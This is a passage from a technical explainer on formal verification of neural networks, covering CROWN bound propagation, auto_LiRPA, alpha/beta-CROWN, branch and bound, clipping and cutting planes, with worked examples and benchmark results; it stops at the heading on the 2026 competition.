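We start with b = 0. The sum x1 + x2 ranges from −1 to 3, so z1 lies in [−1, 3] and z2 in [−2, 2], which makes both neurons unstable.

Intervals put ReLU(z1) in [0, 3] and ReLU(z2) in [0, 2], so the lower bound on g is 0 − 2 = −2.

In CROWN, ReLU(z1) has coefficient +1 and gets its lower line. Here u = 3 exceeds |l| = 1, so a = 1 and the line is z1. ReLU(z2) has coefficient −1 and gets its upper line, 2·(z2 + 2)/4 = 0.5·z2 + 1. Therefore

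g ≥ z1 − (0.5·z2 + 1)

Replacing z1 and z2 with their definitions gives

g ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 + x2 − 1) − 1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5

Half of the dependence on x1 and x2 has cancelled. The right-hand side has a minimum of −1 at x1 = x2 = −0.5, so CROWN's lower bound is −1.

The true minimum is 0. As x1 + x2 increases, g stays at 0 until the sum reaches 0, rises with the sum to 1, and then stays at 1. At the point where CROWN's linear function reaches −1, g is 0, so the point is not a counterexample. The whole gap comes from the lower line for z1, which is −1 there while the ReLU is 0.

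For the upper bound, each neuron uses its other line. This gives ReLU(z1) ≤ 0.75·z1 + 0.75 and ReLU(z2) ≥ z2, since the lower line's slope a is set to 1 when u = |l|. Substituting these gives g ≤ 1.75 − 0.25·(x1 + x2), which has a maximum of 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3, and the true maximum is 1.

Suppose the property is g > 0 and b = 1.2. The bias shifts every result by 1.2, so the interval bound is −0.8, which is inconclusive. CROWN's bound is 0.2, which proves the property.

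### The output-bound theorem

For a network with m layers, write the chosen line for neuron i of layer k as p_i·z + t_i. To bound output j from below, let s(m) be a row with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. For a margin, it has +1 for the correct class and −1 for the rival. Then, working backward from k = m − 1,

v(k) = s(k+1)·W(k+1)

s(k)_i = v(k)_i·p_i

Here v(k) holds the coefficients of the layer's outputs and s(k) those of its weighted sums. Neuron i uses its lower line if v(k)_i ≥ 0 and its upper line otherwise. At the input, v(0) = s(1)·W(1). The constants that accumulate on the way are

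C = Σ s(k)·b(k) + Σ v(k)·t(k)

where the first sum runs over layers 1 to m and the second over layers 1 to m − 1.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues, in slightly different notation, states that if every pair of lines encloses its activation function between valid pre-activation bounds, then

f_j(x) ≥ v(0)·x + C for every x in the region

and that the opposite choice of lines gives a linear upper bound. If the region contains all points within distance ε of x0, measured in the p-norm, the lower bound has the closed form

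γ = v(0)·x0 − ε·‖v(0)‖_q + C, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. It measures how far a linear function can fall within one unit of distance:

- For p = ∞, each coordinate can change by ε. The worst input moves every coordinate against the sign of its coefficient, so q = 1 and the norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.
- For p = 2, the distance is the ordinary straight-line one. The worst input moves directly against v(0), so q = 2 and the norm is the length of v(0).
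- For p = 1, ε limits the total change across coordinates. The worst input spends it all on the coordinate with the largest coefficient, so q = ∞ and the norm is that coefficient's absolute value.

In the example with b = 0, the box is the p = ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0.5, 0.5). With v(0) = (0.5, 0.5), C = −0.5 and v(0)·x0 = 0.5, we get γ = 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1, as before. The balls of radius 1 for p = 2 and p = 1 lie inside the box, so the same lines remain valid and give γ ≈ −0.71 and γ = −0.5. For a box whose sides have different lengths, we can find the minimum without a norm by using the same sign rule that interval bound propagation uses for a weighted sum.

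The proof of the theorem is an induction from the output to the input. The claim at layer k is that, for every x in the region,

f_j(x) ≥ v(k)·a(k) + C_k

where a(k) is the list of the layer's outputs and C_k is the constant collected so far. At k = m − 1 this is an equality, because the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer.

Suppose the claim holds at layer k, and consider one term, v_i·σ(z_i). Since z_i lies between its pre-activation bounds, σ(z_i) lies between its two lines. If v_i is positive or zero, the term is at least v_i times the lower line. If v_i is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the term is at least v_i times the upper line. Adding these inequalities over all neurons gives a lower bound linear in z(k). Substituting z(k) = W(k)·a(k−1) + b(k) gives the claim at layer k − 1. Repeating this step down to layer 0 proves the theorem, because a(0)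 is the input x. Minimising the resulting bound over the region gives the closed form.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding error in a real computation needs separate treatment.

### Bounds for the earlier layers

The theorem takes the pre-activation bounds l and u as given, but CROWN has to compute them. Each neuron in layer k is the output of a smaller network that stops at layer k, so the same procedure can bound it.

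CROWN bounds the layers in order, from first to last. In layer 1, every z is a weighted sum of the inputs, so CROWN can compute its minimum and maximum over the region exactly. These determine the lines for layer 1. With those lines, CROWN works backward from layer 2 to the input to obtain l and u for layer 2. It repeats this process for each later layer, up to the output. The bounds are valid at every layer by a second induction. If they are valid for layers 1 to k − 1, the lines there are valid, so the theorem gives valid bounds for layer k.

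Moving coefficients back through the layers accounts for most of the computation. In a network with n neurons per layer, moving one neuron's coefficients back through one layer takes about n² multiplications, so doing this for all n neurons in a layer takes about n³. Layer k requires about k such moves, so the total over m layers is proportional to m²n³. Doubling the width therefore makes the calculation take about eight times as long, and doubling the depth about four times as long. Evaluating the network on one input takes only about mn² multiplications.

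Modern implementations avoid some of this work. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ program that first runs interval bound propagation through the whole network. If the interval bounds show that a ReLU is stable, Luna keeps them, because a stable ReLU needs no approximation and tighter bounds would not change its line. Luna then runs backward passes only for the unstable neurons, and skips the first layer, where the interval bounds are already exact.

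CROWN-IBP, a variant that takes less computation, uses interval bounds for all the hidden layers and makes only one backward pass, from the output. Its output bounds are still sound but usually looser, because wide pre-activation bounds make more neurons unstable and move the two lines of each unstable neuron further apart.

### Finding the largest certifiable ε

Solving the closed form for ε does not give the largest region CROWN can certify around an input, because v(0) and C also depend on ε. A larger region widens the pre-activation bounds, which changes the lines.

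Zhang and colleagues therefore use a binary search. They pick an ε, compute the bounds from the first layer to the last, and check whether the margin's lower bound is positive. If it is, they increase ε, and if not, they decrease it, until the largest ε that passed and the smallest that failed are close enough. Any ε that passes the check is a certified radius, and so is every smaller one, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. To cover all wrong answers, they repeat the search for each rival class and take the smallest result.

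For the two-neuron example with b = 1.2 and centre (0.5, 0.5), CROWN's lower bound is 2.2 − 2ε. The search succeeds at ε = 1 (bound 0.2), fails at 1.5 (−0.8) and 1.25 (−0.3), and converges to 1.1. Interval bounds certify the property only up to ε = 0.6. The property actually holds for any ε, because g is at least 1.2 everywhere. A certified radius is a lower limit on how far the input can safely move, and the true distance to the nearest violation may be much larger.

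### The 2018 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they took 100 random test images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and picked a random wrong class as the target. They then searched for the largest ε at which CROWN could prove that the target class would not score higher than the correct one. All methods ran on a single processor thread.

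These are the average results for ReLU networks when every pixel may change by up to ε:

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Fast-Lin: certified ε | CROWN: certified ε | Fast-Lin: time per image | CROWN: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 × 1024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

CROWN's certified ε was 21% larger on the MNIST network and 26% larger on the CIFAR-10 network, and computing it took roughly twice as long. The two methods differ only in the slope of the lower line, so the gain comes entirely from choosing that slope separately for each neuron. On MNIST, the gain grew with depth and was about 9% with two layers and 16% with three. The largest network had six layers of 2,048 neurons and took about 50 seconds per image.

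However, the certified distances were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit colour value is about 0.0039, so 0.00169 is less than half a step. On average, CROWN could not certify the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

This partly reflects real weakness in the networks and partly loose bounds. For the four-layer MNIST network, an attack found images that the network assigned to the target class at an average distance of 0.130, about 13 times the certified value. The true minimum lies between the two. For the two-layer network, the attack's distance was only about four times the certified one, so the uncertainty grew with depth. A random target class is also easier to rule out than the class with the second-highest score, against which CROWN's average certified distance for the four-layer network fell to 0.00861.

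Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with smooth activation functions. For three-layer MNIST networks, the average certified ε was 0.0118 with tanh, 0.0212 with sigmoid and 0.0258 with ReLU. These were separately trained networks, so the differences do not show which activation function has the tightest lines. The smooth functions added about 30% to the running time on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10.

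The paper also describes a version that bounds activation functions with parabolas. It produced some of the largest certified distances on small two-layer networks, but it requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas the linear version uses a formula.

### auto_LiRPA and general computation graphs

The original CROWN code handled only networks whose layers form a single chain. This excluded many networks, such as residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and Transformers, which multiply computed values together. Researchers extended CROWN to several such designs, but each needed its own derivation and code.

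Xu and colleagues replaced these special cases with one algorithm for any computation graph and released it as the library auto_LiRPA. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, a general term for methods that bound a network with linear functions. The user supplies an ordinary model written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and the library derives the bounds automatically, much as PyTorch derives gradients.

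Each type of operation needs one local rule, which turns a linear bound on its output into a linear bound on its inputs. For weighted sums the rule is exact, and for activation functions it uses the two lines. A product x·y needs a flat surface in place of a line. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)·(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

Similar arguments with the upper limits give the other bounds on a product. Li and colleagues list rules for division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, maximum and softmax, among others.

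The algorithm starts with coefficient 1 on the output and 0 everywhere else. It then goes through the operations in reverse order, applying each local rule and adding the resulting coefficients to the operation's inputs. If a value feeds several later operations, the algorithm adds up the contributions from all of them before moving further back. For example, h reaches the output F = ReLU(h) − h by two routes. If h lies in [−1, 3], the ReLU's lower line is h, so it contributes a coefficient of +1, and the direct connection contributes −1. The total is 0, so F ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum, whereas interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −3.

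The soundness proof has the same structure as before. At every stage, the output is at least a weighted sum of values in the graph plus a constant. Each step replaces one term of that sum with a linear lower bound on the term, which keeps the inequality true. The algorithm visits each operation exactly once, so it finishes with an expression in the inputs alone.

### Forward, backward and mixed passes

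auto_LiRPA can also carry linear bounds forward, from the input towards the output. Xu and colleagues compare the options on a small network with x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]:

- r1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) and r2 = ReLU(−3·x1 + 4·x2)
- R1 = ReLU(4·r1 − 2·r2) and R2 = ReLU(2·r1 + r2)
- output = −2·R1 + R2

Using zero as the lower line for every unstable ReLU, they obtain the following bounds. The last row gives the exact range for comparison.

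| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |

The backward pass gives a better lower bound because it combines R1 and R2 before choosing lines for r1 and r2. Combining them gives −1.5·r1 + 2.75·r2 − 31.5, in which part of the dependence on r1 has cancelled. A forward pass must bound R1 and R2 separately, without accounting for how the output combines them.

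The method that needs the least computation depends on the shape of the network. Once the pre-activation bounds are known, a backward pass takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation per output. A forward pass takes about as much as one ordinary evaluation per input coordinate, so it suits networks with few inputs and many outputs. Users can mix the methods, for example by bounding the hidden layers with intervals or a forward pass and then making one backward pass from the output.

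The final minimisation is a separate step, so the input region does not have to be a ball or box. Xu and colleagues considered sentences in which an attacker may replace up to six words with listed synonyms. A linear function of the sentence is a sum of one term per word, so their program can find its exact minimum by going through the words in order and recording the lowest total so far for each number of replacements.

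One test of these bounds used a Transformer that judges whether a film review is positive, with 82.0% accuracy on unaltered sentences. With one word replacement allowed, intervals certified correct answers for only 0.6% of the test sentences, while a forward pass followed by a backward pass certified 65.0%. With six replacements allowed, the forward and backward passes certified 38.7%. For an LSTM, an older type of language network, none of the methods tested certified even 1% unless the training had taken the bounds into account.

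Because the bounds are differentiable, developers can include them in training. The usual approach needs a bound for every class margin, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Xu and colleagues instead treated the training loss as the network's output, so they had only one number to bound. This made training with the bounds feasible on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with about three to five times the computation of ordinary training.

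auto_LiRPA now computes the bounds inside both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier. Because it runs in Python, tools written in other languages can be slow to start it and awkward to connect to it, which is why LeCates and Wu wrote Luna. On the problems from the 2025 competition that Luna supports, its bounds were as tight as auto_LiRPA's or tighter, and it was faster overall. It supports far fewer operations, with ReLU and sigmoid as its only activation functions.

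## Tightening a bound that is inconclusive

A negative lower bound proves nothing either way. Take the two-neuron network from the last section, g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + b, with x1 and x2 in [−0.5, 1.5], z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = z1 − 1. If b = 0.7, CROWN's lower bound is −0.3, although g never falls below 0.7. To settle the question, a verifier usually goes through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

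1. Search for a counterexample with a gradient attack. This takes little time and can disprove the property outright.
2. Optimise the slopes of the lower lines (α-CROWN). This repeats the backward pass up to a few hundred times, but needs no case analysis.
3. Split the problem into cases and bound each one (branch and bound). This can settle any question about a ReLU network eventually, but the number of cases may grow exponentially.
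4. Add cutting planes, which are constraints that link several neurons. They are worth their cost when the cases multiply faster than the verifier can settle them.
5. Stop and report "unknown".

Steps 3 and 4 often run together, since cuts tighten the bound in every case.

### Searching for a counterexample first

An attack tries to minimise F, whereas CROWN bounds F from below. If the attack finds an input in the region with F ≤ 0, the property is false and tightening the bounds would waste time. Attacks account for most of the counterexamples found. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, which can disprove a property only by attack, found about 85% as many counterexamples as the winning tool.

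A failed attack is only weak evidence that no counterexample exists. The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed the SoundnessBench benchmark to the competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe it as containing deliberately planted counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find. On g with b = 0.7, an attack moves towards inputs with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, where the output is flat at 0.7, and stops there without finding a counterexample. None exists in this case, but the attack cannot establish that.

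### α-CROWN: optimising the slopes

The lower line of an unstable ReLU may have any slope a from 0 to 1, and CROWN picks one by a rule of thumb. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats these slopes as variables, usually written α, and searches for the values that give the highest lower bound. This method is called α-CROWN.

For g, leaving a open gives

g ≥ (a − 0.5)·(x1 + x2) − 0.5 + b

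The sum x1 + x2 ranges from −1 to 3. If a is above 0.5, the right-hand side is smallest when the sum is −1, and its minimum is b − a. If a is below 0.5, it is smallest when the sum is 3, and its minimum is b − 2 + 3a. The best choice is a = 0.5, which matches the slope of the other neuron's upper line, so the x1 + x2 terms cancel and leave b − 0.5. With b = 0.7, the default slope of 1 gives a bound of −0.3, while a slope of 0.5 gives +0.2, which proves the property. The rule of thumb could not have found this slope because it uses only z1.

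A real network has thousands of slopes, so α-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent. After each step, it resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point.

The slopes in early layers also affect the pre-activation bounds of later layers, which determine the upper lines there. α-CROWN can therefore tighten those lines as it optimizes the slopes. Earlier verifiers typically solved a linear program that encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle formed by zero, z and the upper line. If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the best slopes give the same answer as this linear program. But the linear program has to keep those bounds fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN can adjust them, so it can produce tighter bounds than the linear program, and it is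 ten to a hundred times faster on a graphics processor.

On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, a branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programs took an average of 2,855 seconds per problem and timed out on 54% of them. The new verifier, also using branch and bound, averaged 82 seconds and timed out on 1.6%. It examined about four times as many cases, but each required far less computation. Part of the speedup came from bounding hundreds of cases at once on the graphics processor.

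Now let b = 0.3. The true minimum of g is 0.3, but the best slope gives a lower bound of only −0.2, so adjusting the slopes further cannot tighten this bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* explains why. It covers every method that encloses each activation function separately in a convex region. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle. At x1 + x2 = 0, the triangles allow ReLU(z1) = 0 and ReLU(z2) = 0.5, which makes g equal to b − 0.5. The true value of ReLU(z2) there is 0, since z2 = −1, but that neuron's triangle also includes 0.5. The relaxation does not rule this value out because it does not represent how the two neurons are related.

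The paper proves that this limit applies to several methods that seem different, including those that solve the dual problem, where multipliers replace the constraints, and then measures how much the limit matters. Computing the limit exactly requires solving linear programs for the pre-activation bounds of every neuron as well as for the output, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. One network tested was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to resist attacks. For ε = 0.03, an exact solver with a time limit showed that between 4.2% and 5.8% of test images were misclassified or could be made so. A fast relaxation guaranteed only that this figure was at most 13.4%. The best possible relaxation lowered that bound to 10.0%, which closed less than half of the gap to the exact solver's result.

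α-CROWN is subject to the same barrier. It can beat a linear program that uses loose pre-activation bounds, but not one that uses the best bounds obtainable with triangles at every layer.

Later work showed that a method can overcome the barrier while still relaxing neurons one at a time. The triangle relaxes a ReLU as a function of one number, z, without using the separate values that were added to make z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together, as one function of all the neuron's inputs. This relaxation is tighter than the triangle, and a fast algorithm based on it outperformed the strongest possible method under the old barrier.

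However, it does not help with g. The second neuron outputs 0 at (−0.5, −0.5) and 2 at (1.5, 1.5). The point (0, 0) is a quarter of the way between them, so any convex relaxation of this neuron must allow an output of 0.5 there. The bound stays at −0.2, and improving it requires either splitting the problem into cases or relating the two neurons to each other.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can split an unstable ReLU into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. If both cases have positive lower bounds, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier splits another neuron in each undecided case, which produces a tree. The search ends when every branch has a positive bound or when the verifier finds a counterexample.

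Splitting g on the sign of z1, with b = 0.3 and the old upper line for z2, gives

- z1 ≥ 0: g ≥ 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.2
- z1 ≤ 0: g ≥ −0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.2

Minimising these expressions over the whole input box gives −0.7 and −1.7, both worse than the −0.2 obtained without splitting. Each minimum occurs at inputs outside its case. The expression for z1 ≥ 0, for instance, is smallest at x1 + x2 = −1, where z1 is negative. If the verifier considers only inputs that satisfy each case's split condition, both minima occur at x1 + x2 = 0 and equal −0.2.

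That is still no improvement, because the upper line for z2 still covers its old range, [−2, 2]. The split has narrowed this range, so the verifier should recompute it:

- If z1 ≥ 0, then z2 lies in [−1, 2]. Its upper line becomes (2/3)·(z2 + 1), which gives g ≥ (x1 + x2)/3 + 0.3. Since x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the bound is 0.3.
- If z1 ≤ 0, then z2 lies in [−2, −1]. Both ReLUs output zero, and g is exactly 0.3.

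Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. Splitting worked only after the verifier enforced the split condition and updated the other neuron's range. Each of these steps takes extra computation, which matters when there are millions of cases.

### β-CROWN: enforcing a split

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to enforce split conditions within the ordinary backward pass. Suppose a case requires z_i ≥ 0, and let β be any number that is at least 0. Then β·z_i is at least 0 for every input in the case, so

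F(x) ≥ F(x) − β·z_i(x)

CROWN can compute a lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole box, and this is also a lower bound on F for every input in the case. If the case requires z_i ≤ 0, the added term is +β·z_i.

In the backward pass, this changes one coefficient per split neuron. In the notation of the output-bound theorem, where v(k)_i is the coefficient of neuron i's output and s(k)_i that of its weighted sum,

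- split with z_i ≥ 0: s(k)_i = v(k)_i − β_i
- split with z_i ≤ 0: s(k)_i = β_i

Everything else stays the same, including the closed form at the input. Each split neuron has its own β, and setting every β to zero gives CROWN's bound.

For the case z1 ≥ 0 of g, with the old line for z2, the bound becomes the minimum over the box of

(0.5 − β)·(x1 + x2) − 0.2

| β | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 |
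| 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1.7 |

All four bounds are valid, and β = 0.5 gives the tightest. β-CROWN searches for good values by gradient ascent, resetting any negative β to zero. The search can stop at any time, because a poor β makes the bound looser but still valid. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best α and β together give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

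The multipliers also handle contradictory splits. For g, no input satisfies both z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, because z2 = z1 − 1. Without multipliers, CROWN treats this empty case as g = 1.3 − (x1 + x2) and finds a minimum of −1.7. No unstable neurons remain to split, so it cannot improve this bound. Xu and colleagues proved that CROWN with neuron splits is incomplete for this reason, and their verifier called a linear-program solver when it could make no further progress. With multipliers, the verifier adds β1·z1 − β2·z2. Choosing β1 = 1 + β2 cancels x1 + x2 and leaves 1.3 + β2, which is positive and grows without limit as β2 increases. In general, the bound for an empty case can grow without limit, so the verifier can detect and discard the case. β-CROWN with splits on ReLU neurons is therefore complete.

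Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. It averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6% of the problems, while the earlier α-CROWN verifier averaged 695 seconds and timed out on 17%. Both used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split.

That rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. A newer rule, filtered smart branching, takes the best few candidates, computes bounds for each and keeps the split that raises the bound most. It reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the time to 118 seconds.

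### Splitting the input box instead

A verifier can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. Narrower input ranges give narrower pre-activation ranges throughout the network, so the lines fit more closely. For g with b = 0.3, cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 gives a bound of 0.3 on the upper half but −0.03 on the lower half. Cutting the lower half at x2 = 0.5 proves the property on both pieces. The proof uses three boxes, whereas splitting on z1 takes two cases.

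Each piece is an ordinary input region, so plain CROWN can bound it without multipliers, and no piece is empty. The method also works for any operation that CROWN can relax, including the products and sines in a controller's equations of motion. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

The work needed to split the input box can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each input once makes 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2^3072 for the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image. For images, splitting neurons is usually better, because splitting a few influential ones may be enough. In their experiments on clipping, a further refinement, Zhou and colleagues split the input box for ACAS Xu, controllers with Lyapunov functions and networks used in database systems, and split neurons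 for image classifiers. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can split both.

### GenBaB: splitting other activation functions

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so zero is the natural place to split it. Tanh and sigmoid have no such point, so GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles general functions, picks a point s and creates the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. The multiplier then applies to z − s instead of z.

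Splitting a tanh neuron's input range narrows the range but doesn't remove the relaxation. On [−3, 3], CROWN's two lines are about 0.65 apart. After a split at zero, each half can use a chord and a parallel tangent, which are about 0.44 apart. The verifier may have to split the same neuron several times, while a ReLU needs only one split.

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on small vision transformers, which combine several nonlinear operations. It proved 59% of the properties, in an average of 22 seconds each. Clipping raised the share to 61% and halved the average time. No tool had disproved any of the rest, so much of this benchmark remained undecided.

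### Clipping: updating the earlier layers

Recomputing every pre-activation bound after every split usually takes too much computation, so most implementations compute these bounds once, at the start, and then optimise only the output bound in each case. For g, this would leave the output bound at −0.2 in both cases, although recomputing the pre-activation bounds could have given 0.3.

Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, recovers much of the loss without new backward passes. It stores the linear bounds that the first pass produced for each neuron in terms of the input, then minimises them again over the remaining part of the input region. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

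Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest one that contains all the remaining inputs. In the z1 ≤ 0 case of g, x1 + x2 is at most 0 and x2 is at least −0.5, so x1 is at most 0.5, and by the same reasoning so is x2. In this smaller box, z2 is at most 0, so the second ReLU is off and the bound is 0.3. In the z1 ≥ 0 case, however, the same reasoning gives only x1 ≥ −1.5, which removes nothing.

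Complete clipping handles this case by keeping x1 + x2 ≥ 0 as a constraint and minimising each chosen neuron's linear bound subject to it. For z2, the minimum is −1, the value the proof needed. With a single constraint, the calculation has one multiplier, and sorting a list of candidate values finds its best value exactly. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

The output bound can also constrain which inputs still need checking. With the default slope and b = 0.3, CROWN shows that g ≥ 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.2 over the original box, which proves the property wherever x1 + x2 > 0.4. The remaining inputs fit in the box [−0.5, 0.9] × [−0.5, 0.9], where a slope of 2/7 gives a lower bound of about 0.014. This proves the property without splitting any neuron. A looser bound can be more useful for clipping than a tighter one. The optimised slope of 0.5 gives a tighter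 bound over the original box, the constant −0.2, but this is positive nowhere and so removes no inputs.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three competition benchmarks in which the verifier splits the input box. Each entry gives the number of cases in millions and the total time for the properties proved:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
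| Lyapunov functions | 142.3; 115 s | 92.4; 99 s | 5.3; 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2; 281 s | 3.1; 151 s | 1.5; 169 s |
| Database systems | 4.4; 1,581 s | 2.7; 1,194 s | 2.1; 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest cases, cutting the number by 96% on the Lyapunov benchmark. But each case took more computation, and on the database networks complete clipping took almost twice as long as no clipping. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks.

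The benefit was clearer on harder problems. For a two-dimensional quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Complete clipping finished in 22 hours, after checking 1.1 billion cases. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

Clipping became part of α,β-CROWN for the 2025 competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the tool's developers say it can cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half for Lyapunov functions. The time saving in the table above is smaller, at 27%.

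### Cutting planes: GCP-CROWN and BICCOS

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every real input but rules out some of the impossible combinations that a relaxation allows. For g, z2 is always less than z1, so

ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) ≥ 0

This rules out the combination of 0 and 0.5 that held the bound at −0.2. It enters the calculation in the same way as a split condition. For any γ ≥ 0,

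g ≥ g − γ·(ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2))

With γ = 1, the ReLU terms cancel and g ≥ b = 0.3, so a single cut proves the property without any case splitting.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN to accept any cutting-plane inequality. It gets these cuts from a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. The network can be written exactly as such a program, with one on-off variable for each unstable ReLU, and the solver generates cuts while solving it. According to the paper, cuts designed for neural networks might be stronger or quicker to find.

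BICCOS obtains cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs where neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off. Any counterexample must then have a different pattern. With p = 1 for a neuron that is on and p = 0 for one that is off, the corresponding cut is

p3 − p7 ≤ 0

This cut excludes only the pattern p3 = 1, p7 = 0. The verifier can add it in every other branch, so a proof found in one branch helps in the others. BICCOS also tries to drop conditions from the pattern, because a proof that needs fewer conditions gives a stronger cut. Unlike the cut for g, this kind of cut may exclude real inputs, but only inputs for which the property is already proved.

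Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the same benchmarks. On oval22, a set of 30 CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN proved 20, while GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each proved 25. BICCOS averaged 32 seconds per proof, and GCP-CROWN averaged 64. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, β-CROWN certified 71.0% of the images, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%; the upper limit was 76.5%. BICCOS with clipping proved 27 of the oval22 problems, more than either alone.

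### How far each approach gets past the barrier

A split passes the barrier by changing the triangles. A split ReLU is linear, and narrower ranges shrink the triangles of other neurons. A cut leaves the triangles alone and excludes combinations of values across neurons. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with three verifiers that use tighter relaxations instead of splits. kPoly and PRIMA enclose groups of neurons together, and OptC2V uses the single-neuron relaxation from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 MNIST images that each method certified:

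| Network | CROWN | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers × 100 neurons | 16.0 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| 8 layers × 200 neurons | 25.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| Small convolutional | 15.8 | 34.7 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |

All the tighter relaxations far outperformed CROWN, but splitting did better still and was also faster than PRIMA on these networks. Splitting left almost no images undecided on the convolutional network, but on the eight-layer network 17.6% of the images were still neither certified nor successfully attacked.

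The leading tools now combine these techniques. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, with α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds making it easier to solve. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, uses optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

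### Stopping and reporting "unknown"

A complete verifier will eventually reach an answer, but perhaps not within the time a user has. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

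Before giving up, the user can check whether the lowest bound among the open cases is still rising. If it is, more time may be enough. If it has stalled while the number of cases keeps growing, a different approach is more promising, such as adding cuts or switching between neuron and input splits. The user can also prove the property on a smaller region, but has to report this as a weaker claim.

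If the search is interrupted, the lowest bound over all the cases, open and closed, is still a certified lower bound on F for the whole region. If that bound is −0.02, the verifier has proved F ≥ −0.02 but has not decided whether F > 0. This may be useful if the requirement included a safety allowance. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe, even if an attack has failed to find a counterexample.

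## Which networks can be certified in practice

Current verifiers can often prove or disprove properties of image classifiers with a few million parameters when the input region is small. For language models, most results so far cover single components or very small input changes. Much of the public evidence comes from the VNN-COMP competition, which runs many tools on the same problems.

### The 2026 competition

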